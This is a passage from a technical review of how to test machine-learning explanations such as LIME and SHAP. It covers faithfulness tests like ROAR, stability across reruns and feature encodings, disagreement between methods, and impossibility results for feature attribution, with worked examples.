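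*AttributionLab* (2023) builds image models whose mechanism is known in advance and uses them to test occlusion, which covers part of an image and records the change in output. Occlusion passed when the cover had the images' true background colour, a very dark grey, but failed when it was black, so even a small mismatch in colour can matter.

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino et al., May 2026) shows the same effect on tabular data. The benchmark compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, which replaces each feature with its average and records the change in output, on predictions by logistic regressions, random forests and boosted trees across 32 datasets. Its main measure is the correlation between the attributions and the changes in output when features are perturbed, so 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

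Pereira and colleagues grouped the models by predictive performance. For predictions that all the models got right, the average score in these groups ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 for feature ablation, from 0.28 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP, and from −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME. Pereira and colleagues suggest that feature ablation scored highest because it perturbs the data in much the same way as the test. The scores depended little on whether the model was right. In every group, Kernel SHAP's average for predictions that all the models got wrong was within 0.07 of its average for correct ones.

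LIME's low scores are probably due largely to its settings. Pereira and colleagues used 200 altered copies and a width of 0.1, although the datasets had 93 features on average. For a table that size, the LIME package would default to a width of about 7. At 0.1, most copies may have had almost no influence on the fit. Kernel SHAP also had only 200 samples, while feature ablation needs no sampling.

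The benchmark's deletion test gave very different results from the correlation measure, although both are supposed to measure faithfulness. Among the models with the weakest predictive performance, feature ablation scored 0.88 and LIME 0.08 on the correlation measure, but they scored 0.635 and 0.632 on the deletion test. Scoring a random ranking as well would have helped to show whether the deletion test could detect a bad explanation at all.

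With other settings, LIME can do as well as SHAP. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tests both methods on sets of models that predict about equally well, and scores them with a rank correlation on which random attributions get about 0. On California house prices, LIME scored 0.71 and SHAP 0.63. On wine quality, LIME scored 0.31 and SHAP 0.29. The dataset made far more difference than the method, so a score from one dataset is weak evidence of how faithful the same method will be on another.

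Kernel SHAP can outperform methods that remove one feature at a time. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), it clearly beat single-word deletion on three faithfulness measures across six models that make decisions from text. This is likely because some of these measures remove several words together, and single-word deletion can't detect words that matter only in combination. Filling in removed words with a mask placeholder lowered the scores, because the resulting text was unlike the models' usual inputs.

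Redundancy can also make a correct explanation fail a deletion test. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent" and either word is enough for a positive prediction, deleting the top-ranked one leaves the prediction unchanged, even though the model uses both.

### Removing features and retraining

A model's accuracy can fall after a deletion because information was lost or because the altered inputs are unlike those it was trained on. To measure how much the second cause can matter, Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the altered images reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

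The ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) test ranks the pixels of every training and test image by attribution, replaces the top 10%, 30% or more with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch after each removal. If the explanation is good, these networks should be much less accurate than networks trained after the same share of pixels is removed at random.

Hooker and colleagues checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features at the top. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone, which showed that the ranking was bad.

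On three large image datasets, the three basic methods tested, all of which use the network's gradients, did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better. LIME and SHAP weren't tested, and computing time is one obstacle to testing them. At ten minutes per image, explaining ImageNet's 1.2 million training images with LIME would take more than 20 years.

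Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but the test then measures a new model, which needn't use the same features as the old one. Suppose a lending model relies on income and ignores postcode, which carries the same information. A faithful explanation ranks income first. When income is removed, the retrained model uses postcode instead, so its accuracy hardly falls and the faithful explanation scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed, and they recommend testing many levels of removal to catch this.

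*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that an explanation's ROAR score can improve when the explanation loses information about the model. In its counterexample, the features are two coin tosses, and the label is always the result of the first. If a bad model relies on the second coin, a faithful explanation ranks that coin highest. ROAR removes it, the retrained model predicts the label from the first coin, and the explanation fails the test. A fixed ranking that always puts the first coin on top gets a perfect score, though it uses no information about the model.

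The same weakness appears with real images. Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps before running ROAR. Blurring uses neither the model nor the image, so it can't add information about what the model does, yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because blurring the maps causes ROAR to remove whole regions, which are harder to reconstruct than scattered pixels. On a dataset of bird photographs, the retrained network was 71% accurate when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% accurate when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. LIME attributes whole patches of an image, so this bias would probably improve its score too.

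### How far researchers agree

Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations without human participants, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Faithfulness, which they call fidelity, is the most common target, with 18 groups addressing it directly and another three in part. They consider it the most critical property for trustworthiness, but found no universally accepted way to measure it. The most popular approach, with 119 publications, is to compare explanations with a supposedly correct answer. The next, with 75, is to remove or alter features in order of importance. Only ten publications propose measures that retrain the model.

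Few of the measures have a threshold for a good score, so a score of 0.6, for example, means little on its own. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend using several different measures and comparing each score with that of a random or naive explanation. They didn't test the measures against each other, so their review can't show which ones tend to agree. Beating a random explanation is a minimal requirement, but the comparison is worth including in any test, since three well-known gradient methods did not beat one in Hooker and colleagues' experiments.

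## Stability: does the explanation survive a rerun, a small change or another method?

Faithfulness tests score one explanation at a time, but running LIME twice on the same prediction may produce two different explanations, and SHAP may produce a third. An explanation is stable if it changes little when someone recomputes it or slightly alters the input. People also tend to expect the same explanation when the data are encoded differently or when they use another method. Explanations change for different reasons in these four cases, and not every change is a fault.

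| What the user changes | Why the explanation changes | Is this a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, only reruns the method | The method uses random samples | Yes, but more samples reduce it |
| The input, slightly | The model behaves differently there, or the method exaggerates a small difference | Only in the second case |
| The encoding of a feature | The model receives different numbers, or training on them produces a different model | Usually not |
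| The method | The methods measure different things, or one of them measures badly | Only in the second case |

### Rerunning the same method

LIME draws its altered copies at random, and Kernel SHAP draws random groups of features when there are too many to query them all, so each run fits its regression to different data. In the earlier example of the review "not bad film", where the classifier doesn't use "film", the attributions depend on which two partial reviews Kernel SHAP queries in addition to the full and empty ones.

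| Reviews queried | "not" | "bad" | "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| "bad film" and "not film" | +0.8 | +0.5 | −0.9 |
| All four | +0.35 | +0.05 | 0 |

Both small runs give the largest attribution to the irrelevant word, but with opposite signs. Their average is exactly right, so the errors are random rather than consistently in one direction.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, explained one prediction about a person's income 250 times and found that on real data, too, nearly all of the error was variance between runs. They prove that the variance of a slightly modified Kernel SHAP is inversely proportional to the number of samples, and suggest that the same holds for the standard version. The error therefore shrinks as slowly as it does when sampling orders. They also recommend paired sampling, which queries each sampled group along with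 its complement. The two small runs above query complementary groups, so their errors cancel.

Tree SHAP doesn't sample, so it always gives the same attributions for the same trees and background data. Retraining the trees or drawing new background rows can change the attributions, but then the user is explaining a different model or comparing its predictions against a different baseline.

Kernel SHAP gives identical results on every rerun if there are few enough features to query the model on every group of them. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* reran LIME and SHAP 50 times for each person or case and compared the sets of top features. SHAP's top features were always the same on a dataset with ten features, but not on datasets with 15, 30 and 279. The paper concludes that SHAP is not more stable than LIME in general. Its stability measure ignores the attribution values, so these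 can vary between reruns even when the score is perfect.

An explanation can be repeatable and still miss the features that matter near the input. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, created data with eight features and used a decision tree to divide it into six regions. Within each region, only three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. In several regions, LIME mostly picked the features that divide the data into regions and missed those that determine the label locally. LIME was sampling too widely, so more runs would not have fixed this. Reducing the sampling width to a tenth led LIME to pick the right features for one point.

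Zhang and colleagues also ran LIME on a random forest trained to imitate COMPAS. For two defendants whom COMPAS rated high-risk, LIME consistently picked the same features, including race and age. The researchers considered these explanations trustworthy because they were consistent between runs and similar for both defendants. But consistency between runs shows only that LIME used enough samples, and the similarity is weak evidence because two people in the same risk category may well be alike.

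Error bars can show whether a rerun is likely to change an attribution. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) uses a Bayesian version of the regression in LIME and Kernel SHAP to give each attribution a credible interval, a range that probably contains the value it would reach with unlimited perturbed copies of the input. For one defendant in the COMPAS data, the intervals from 100 copies overlapped too much to identify the most important feature. With 2,000 copies, the intervals were narrow enough to show that it was the defendant's sex.

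Their formula for the number of extra copies needed is

$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar{\pi}\,(W/z)^2} - S$$

Here S is the number of copies so far, s² is the surrogate's weighted mean squared error, and π̄ is the average weight of a copy. W is the margin the user will accept on either side of the attribution, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If 200 copies give an error of 0.05 and an average weight of 0.5, a margin of 0.05 takes about 415 copies beyond those 200, and a margin of 0.025 takes about 2,260 beyond them.

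If an interval includes zero, the attribution's sign is uncertain. A narrow interval shows only that sampling error is small. With enough copies, the intervals shrink toward zero width even if no weighted sum fits the model well, so Slack and colleagues report the quality of the fit separately.

### Moving to a nearly identical input

Two applicants who differ by a few pounds of income would normally expect the same explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure how far this holds with a local version of the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change:

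$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

In this formula, φ(x) is the list of attributions for input x, and x′ is any input within a small distance ε of x. If two inputs are 0.1 apart and their attributions are 0.3 apart, the ratio is 3. The measure is the largest ratio a search can find near x. No particular value counts as good, so the measure is useful mainly for comparing methods.

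Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP explanations were stable for a linear classifier with two inputs but varied a lot between neighbouring points for a small neural network. When they added slight noise to images of handwritten digits, the network's predicted probability barely changed, but the explanations did, sometimes dramatically. LIME was the most sensitive method, probably because it assigns importance to whole patches of the image and leaves most of them out of the explanation.

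Methods that use the network's gradients, the slopes of its output with respect to each input, were generally more stable, but their explanations could still change sharply. In one case, an almost invisible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff moved the predicted probability from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the gradient-based explanation looked completely different.

Some of LIME's measured sensitivity may be variance between runs. If two runs on the same input typically differ by 0.02, then two inputs 0.01 apart will have a ratio of about 2 even if the explanation doesn't depend on the input. The search then picks the largest ratio. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola don't mention using the same random samples for both inputs, which would have removed much of this noise.

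A faithful explanation should also change when the model switches to different features. *ExSum* (2022), a paper on summarising local explanations, gives the example of a decision tree that first tests whether a feature is above 3. Inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, where the tree may use completely different features to classify them. Suppose a lending model judges applicants with less than three years in their job by their savings, and everyone else by their debts. Two applicants on either side of that line could both get a score of 0.8, one because of large savings and the other because of small debts. Their explanations should differ, even if their data and scores are nearly the same.

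So an explanation that changes while the prediction stays the same is not necessarily faulty. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that the right amount of stability depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see its erratic behaviour, while someone using the model to learn about the world may prefer an explanation that leaves out whatever the model uses only at isolated points.

Theory also links unstable explanations to abrupt models. C-LIME is a variant of LIME that makes altered copies of an input by adding noise from a bell curve of width σ. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that C-LIME's attributions can change no faster than the model's steepest slope divided by 2σ. If the steepest slope is 2, the limit is 2 for a width of 0.5 and 10 for a width of 0.1. A steeper model or a smaller σ therefore allows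 the attributions to change faster, though they may not reach this limit. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a weaker assumption, that the model is smooth between most pairs of nearby inputs but not necessarily all.

Despite these results, the sudden changes at the edges of LIME's bins are a fault in the method, because they can occur even where the model is smooth.

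People usually want to apply an explanation to similar cases, which is risky if they know nothing else about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how many possible models an explanation rules out beyond those the prediction already rules out. It finds that common explanations give the user little information unless the user can also assume that the model is robust or simple. Otherwise, the model could do almost anything on nearby inputs. Explaining several of those inputs as well gives some evidence about whether the assumption is reasonable there.

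### Encoding the same feature differently

A dataset can record a person's age as an exact number or as a range, and this choice can alter an explanation. Patel (2026) measured this effect in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. Patel trained a random forest on US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, then gave the same forest the middle of a range in place of each person's age. The experiment used three, five or ten ranges, either equally wide or holding equal numbers of people. Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people each time, running Kernel SHAP three times and LIME five times.

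The forest's predictions hardly changed. Its AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.910 at worst, and the predicted class changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of people. But between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the ranges, had a large change in SHAP's attribution for age while their predicted class stayed the same. The feature rankings barely changed, though. The median correlation between the old and new rankings was never below 0.979, and the top three features stayed the same for the typical person.

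Patel counts a change as large if it exceeds 95% of the differences between SHAP runs on unaltered data. Those differences were tiny, so even a very small change can count as large. Ten ranges with equal numbers of people produced the 45% figure, and the median change in the age attribution was 0.0009, less than a tenth of a percentage point of probability. Three equally wide ranges produced the 94% figure and a median change of 0.02, about 5% of the total size of all the attributions. A change of 0.02 could matter to someone comparing age with another feature of middling importance, but few readers would notice a change of 0.0009.

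The change was also mostly legitimate. With three equally wide age ranges, the forest treated everyone under about 41 as if they were 29, so a 40-year-old should get a different explanation. Patel proves that Kernel SHAP's result is exactly what it would have given for the original forest if the person and the background data had really had the substituted ages.

LIME's age attribution usually changed less than it did between two ordinary runs, and the change was clearly larger than that noise in only two of the six versions. This doesn't make LIME more dependable, because its attributions, measured as shares of the total, varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's, so noise may have hidden a real effect. SHAP's attributions also have to add up to any change in the prediction, while LIME's surrogate can fit such a change by shifting its constant term. The median quality of LIME's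 fit stayed almost the same in every version, so checking it would not have revealed a problem either.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found much bigger changes in ranking when they grouped age into ranges in census data from Virginia. Age moved by as many as 20 places in SHAP's ranking for some people. Where it had been the most important feature, it often fell three to five places.

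Two differences in design probably explain much of the gap. Hwang and colleagues trained a new model for each encoding, so the new explanations describe models that may use age differently. They also gave each category of the non-numeric features its own column. Without those extra columns, a feature could not move 20 places in a dataset with eight features. Patel kept each feature whole. Neither experiment shows that SHAP described a model incorrectly, but both are good reasons to record how the data were encoded alongside any explanation. Otherwise, a reader may take a lower number for age to mean that age matters less to the decision, when someone has only changed the age ranges.

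### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied disagreement between methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who all regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 of the 25 had often found that the methods disagreed.

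The interviewees rarely compared attributions directly, because 24 of the 25 thought numbers from different methods weren't comparable. Instead, they compared the top features, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these comparisons. Suppose one explanation of a loan refusal lists missed payments (negative), income (positive) and age (positive), in that order, and another lists missed payments (negative), age (negative) and income (positive).

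| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that are in both lists | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that are also in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that are in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | How similar the two orders are, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
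| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that are in the same order | 2/3 |

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets: defendants in the COMPAS data, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. It used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, so variance between runs can explain little of the disagreement it found between methods.

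On the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants when explaining a neural network. Feature agreement, the share of top-five features that two methods have in common, was higher, partly because the data have only seven features. Any two lists of five must therefore share at least three, and lists chosen at random would share 71% of their features on average. The methods disagreed more on the German loan data, which have 20 features. They generally disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regressions.

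Disagreement was worst for text. Most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. This measure, rank agreement, is strict because one extra word at the top of a list pushes all the others down a place and can reduce the score to zero. Rank correlations showed less extreme disagreement, at about 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 between Kernel SHAP and the others.

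LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed very well on photographs, sharing 95% of their top patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two of the gradient methods, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of only 0.001. How much two methods disagree therefore depends heavily on the data and on the size of the features, so the disagreement measured on one dataset is a poor guide to another.

### How people choose between explanations

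Krishna and colleagues also surveyed 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Each saw five pairs of explanations of a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, and said whether the two explanations in each pair agreed and which one they would rely on. The participants thought 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had chosen the pairs to show different levels of agreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how often methods disagree.

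When participants saw a disagreement between Kernel SHAP and another method, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time. They chose the least popular method, gradient times input, in only 7.0% of its disagreements. About a third of the reasons they gave were general beliefs about a method, such as that it had better theory behind it or a more recent paper. Another 32% were that an explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME or SHAP suits tabular data.

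Choosing by intuition is especially risky for anyone looking for errors. One interviewee described two explanations of a refused loan, one in which bankruptcy counted towards refusal and another in which it counted against refusal. The interviewee would have trusted the prediction only with the first explanation. If the model had learned to favour bankrupt applicants, picking the explanation that seemed sensible would have hidden the mistake.

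The survey also covered disagreements in participants' own work, which 14 of the 19 who answered had come across. Seven of the 14 used a personal rule, such as choosing a favourite method or the easiest one to run, five described no way of choosing, and the other two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was. The paper's headline figure of 86% combines the first two groups, a total of 12 people. The percentages are rough because the sample was small and made up of people who already used such tools, but few of them had a way of choosing that depended on the model they were explaining.

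### Different answers to different questions

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the earlier credit score example, there are at least three reasonable ways to measure how much each feature matters for the applicant with an income of 60,000 and three missed payments.

| What the attribution measures | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one more unit | +0.5 | −10 |
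| Difference from having zero of each | +30 | −30 |
| Difference from the average applicant | +5 | −20 |

All three rows describe the same model correctly, but missed payments matter 20 times as much as income in the first row, just as much in the second and four times as much in the third.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, all fit a weighted sum to the model near one input. Their explanations can differ because the methods use different altered inputs and measure the error of the fit differently. LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion turn features on and off. Plain gradients use tiny changes to the input, and SmoothGrad uses larger random ones. Integrated gradients scales the whole input up from zero.

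This account fits what Krishna and colleagues observed on tabular data. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with gradient times input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures the effect of a small change, as in the table's first row, and the second measures a difference from zero, as in its second row.

Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any weighted sum can achieve over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. For the review "not bad", d is 0.225, so any weighted sum is off by at least that much for one of the four versions of the review. The proof requires only an input where the explanation does badly and a neighbourhood built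 to contain it. The theorem therefore rules out an explanation that is best everywhere, but it doesn't show that the bad neighbourhood is one the user cares about.

They advise choosing the neighbourhood first and then the method. They also recommend methods that return the model's own weights when the model is linear. For continuous data, that means SmoothGrad or C-LIME, not the usual versions of LIME and Kernel SHAP. This is good advice for someone who wants to know the effect of a small change, but it would be a mistake for someone who wants to know why an applicant scored below average, since the weights alone don't take account of the applicant's values.

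Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, but knowing this helps only users who understand what each one measures. The reasons people gave in the survey suggest that many don't. Some disagreements also come from errors, such as a Kernel SHAP run with too few samples or a LIME explanation that changes at the edge of a bin. Before attributing a disagreement to what the methods measure, a user should rerun both and check that each gives consistent results.

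### Why agreement is not proof

LIME and SHAP can agree because they share the same assumptions, so their agreement doesn't necessarily confirm an explanation, though many people treat it as if it does. In experiments by Han and colleagues, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input gave similar explanations. For a linear regression that predicted countries' life expectancy, all five returned each weight multiplied by the feature's value, rather than the weight itself. The other two methods returned the weights, so a user who wanted the weights would have been wrong to go with the majority.

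The high agreement between LIME and Kernel SHAP on photographs is weak evidence that either was right. Both divided the pictures into the same patches, removed some of them and fitted a weighted sum to the network's outputs. If the network handles the altered pictures poorly, both methods can go wrong in the same way.

Two methods can also agree while both leave something out. SHAP and LIME with equal weights gave identical attributions for "not bad", and neither showed that the two words interact.

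An explanation can pass every stability test and still be useless. Patel points out that a method that always returned the same list of numbers would be perfectly stable, even though it ignored the model. Testing a surprising attribution on the model itself gives better evidence than comparing it with the output of a similar method. If both LIME and SHAP rank income highest, the user can change the applicant's income to several realistic values and see whether the score changes.

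## What a large, small or zero attribution implies

People tend to assume that a positive attribution means raising the feature would raise the output, that a zero means the feature doesn't matter, and that the largest attribution belongs to the most important feature. None of these conclusions follows from the definition of a Shapley value. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes a study of cancer trials that cited Shapley values near zero as evidence that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results.

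Even in a linear model, the sign of an attribution shows only whether a feature's value is better or worse for the score than the average value. It doesn't show whether increasing the feature would raise the score. The earlier credit score adds 0.5 points per thousand of income and subtracts 10 per missed payment, and the average applicant earns 50,000 and has missed one payment. An applicant with no missed payments gets an attribution of +10 for that feature, but more missed payments would lower the score. An applicant who earns 40,000 gets −5 for income, although earning more would raise the score. Someone with exactly average income gets zero for income, even though every extra thousand would add half a point.

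With a linear model, a reader can still work out the direction of a feature's effect by dividing its attribution by the feature's distance from its average. For the applicant who earns 40,000, −5 divided by −10 gives the coefficient of 0.5. This doesn't work for a feature at its average, and a model whose features interact has no single coefficient to recover.

### A feature that determines the output but gets zero

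*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a regression tree with two yes/no features, where all the attribution goes to the feature that doesn't matter and the one that does gets zero.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the input (1, 1), changing feature 2 to 0 doesn't affect the output, but changing feature 1 to 0 moves the output to 1.5. If all four inputs are equally likely, the features are independent, so the interventional and conditional averages are equal.

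| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.75 |
| only feature 1 | 1 |
| only feature 2 | 1.25 |
| both | 1 |

The Shapley values are then

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0.75)+\tfrac12(1-1.25) = 0.125-0.125 = 0$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.25-0.75)+\tfrac12(1-1) = 0.25$$

Feature 1 raises the average by 0.25 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.25 if it is added after feature 2, so its contributions cancel. Feature 2 gets credit only when it is added first, while feature 1 could still be 0 and the output could still be 1.5. Its whole attribution of 0.25 therefore comes from inputs unlike the one being explained.

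The error can be arbitrarily large. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) replace the outputs 1.5 and −0.5 with 1 + 2α and 1 − 6α. Feature 1 still gets an attribution of zero, and feature 2 gets α, for any α. If α is 100, feature 2 gets an attribution of 100, even though the prediction is 1 and feature 2 can't change it.

Besides the tree with three possible outputs, Létoffé and colleagues constructed examples with real-valued features, including one whose output is continuous. At the input they explain, a small increase in feature 1 raises the output, while changing feature 2 has no effect. Yet feature 1 gets an attribution of zero and feature 2 gets a positive one.

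This is consistent with the guarantee that Shapley values assign zero to a feature the model never uses, because the tree does use feature 2 when feature 1 is 0. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish several meanings of "irrelevant". A feature may have no effect on the model's output anywhere, have no effect near one input, or merely have a slope of zero at that input. Feature 2 is irrelevant near (1, 1) but not everywhere. SHAP guarantees a zero only for features that are irrelevant everywhere, and a zero doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant in any of these senses.

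### Crediting the features that guarantee the output

Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function, not Shapley's formula. They keep the formula and propose

$$v(S) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the output}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The corrected scores are based on measures of voting power, which give a coalition a value of 1 if it can win a vote and 0 if it can't. Here, a set of features gets a value of 1 if fixing those features guarantees the output. In the tree, fixing feature 1 guarantees the output and fixing feature 2 doesn't, so their corrected scores are 1 and 0. In general, a feature gets zero exactly when it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the output. For numerical outputs, the user can allow a small tolerance.

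The corrected scores don't show how much a feature affects the output. Suppose the classifier from the "not bad" example labels a review positive if the probability is above 0.5. Only the full phrase exceeds that threshold, so neither word alone guarantees the label, and each gets a score of 0.5. The two features of the credit score also get 0.5 each if the user allows no tolerance, because the exact score depends on both. They would still get 0.5 each if the model gave income a weight of one millionth. The corrected scores are also never negative, so they can't show whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

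They are also hard to compute. Showing that some features guarantee the output requires ruling out every exception, which is infeasible for complex models. nuSHAP, the software that implements the scores, therefore checks for exceptions only in a sample of inputs. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the results may then not fully match the model. A small sample can make a feature look decisive by accident. For example, if no other applicant in the sample has an income near 60,000, fixing income alone will appear to guarantee the output.

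Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features ranked by SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most weight to the top ranks. The average overlap ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers. They conclude that the two rankings have essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the iris data. One would also expect low overlap between scores that measure different things, so the comparison doesn't show how often SHAP misleads people about real models.

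A defender of SHAP can reply that its purpose is only to divide the distance from the average prediction, which is 0.25 in the tree, and not to find what fixes the output. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) calls this division the appeal of the SHAP score. On this view, the 0.25 for feature 2 is correct because inputs where feature 2 is 1 have above-average outputs.

The critics answer that researchers did promise more. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) quotes a claim from earlier work that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. If "the prediction" means the single prediction being explained, feature 2's nonzero attribution contradicts that claim. Feature 1's zero doesn't, because the claim doesn't rule out a zero for influential features. The defence is right about the definition, but it doesn't help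 someone who has to use the list to decide which feature to investigate or change. Kumar and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that the game-theoretic problem Shapley values solve doesn't match the uses people propose for them.

### How distant inputs can produce any attribution

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem extends far beyond specially designed trees. They consider a user who wants to know how the output changes, for example whether it rises or falls, when one feature moves by up to a distance δ from its current value. Their theorem has four premises.

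1. The attributions are complete, so they add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the background data.
2. The method is linear. If the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
3. The class of possible models is rich. Whatever behaviour near the input the user wants to test for, the class includes models that behave that way there and follow straight lines elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition.
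4. Some of the background data lie outside the neighbourhood, meaning that the feature's value there differs from the present one by more than δ.

Interventional SHAP and integrated gradients both meet the first two premises. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but haven't proved one.

The conclusion is that any rule for drawing conclusions from the attributions satisfies

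$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Suppose a user applies a rule to the attributions to decide whether the output responds to a feature at all. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest success rate on any model that responds, and its specificity is its lowest success rate on any model that doesn't. These add up to 100% for a coin toss (50% each) and for always answering "it responds" (100% and 0%). The theorem shows that no rule based on the attributions can exceed that total. A rule that recognises every responsive model at least 90% of the time therefore gets some unresponsive model right at most 10% of the time.

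The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but have the same attribution. In a small version, both models score applicants on income alone. The applicant earns 60,000, and the background data consist of two people, one earning 30,000 and the other 90,000. Each model interpolates linearly between its scores in the table.

| Income | 30,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 | 70,000 | 90,000 |
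|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in the rising model | 35 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 55 |
| Score in the falling model | 35 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 55 |

Both models give the background an average score of 45, so by completeness the attribution of income is 50 − 45 = +5 in both. But a modest raise would help the applicant in the first model and hurt them in the second. The attribution can also take any value without a change to either model between 50,000 and 70,000. It would be zero if the score at 90,000 were 65, and −5 if that score were 75. The argument extends to models with more features because, by linearity, adding functions of the other features doesn't change the attribution of income.

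How much the model's scores must change outside the neighbourhood to shift the attribution depends on the background data. If only one background example in a thousand lies outside the neighbourhood, moving the attribution by 5 means changing that example's score by 5,000, which is too large a change for any sensible credit model. But if the neighbourhood is narrow, most of the background lies outside it, and small changes to those examples' scores are enough.

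The result is more specific than the no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues, which shows that every explanation fits badly in some neighbourhood. Here the explanation fails in the neighbourhood of the input that the user asked about.

The theorem doesn't cover gradients or LIME because their attributions aren't complete. For example, changing the score at 90,000 doesn't affect the gradient at 60,000. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably show whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the neighbourhood is small enough. Over a larger range, gradients can be wrong because the slope may change.

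LIME has this advantage only if its altered copies stay close to the input. In the regression tree, a surrogate that gives all four inputs equal weight has coefficients of +0.5 for feature 1 and +1 for feature 2, which are as misleading as SHAP's attributions. If the copy with both features changed has almost no weight, the coefficients are −0.5 and 0. These are correct, because changing feature 1 from 1 to 0 raises the output by 0.5 and changing feature 2 has no effect. The LIME package's default neighbourhood for tables is so wide that distant inputs affect its attributions too, so LIME isn't trustworthy just because the theorem doesn't cover it.

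### Worst cases and ordinary models

The theorem is about the worst models in a large class, and training may seldom produce them. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* argues more generally that a scenario in which a method misleads people doesn't show that the method does more harm than good. As evidence that SHAP reflects what models do, the essay notes that plotting SHAP values against a feature reproduces the line of a linear model or the curve of an additive one. It acknowledges that interactions make interpretation harder.

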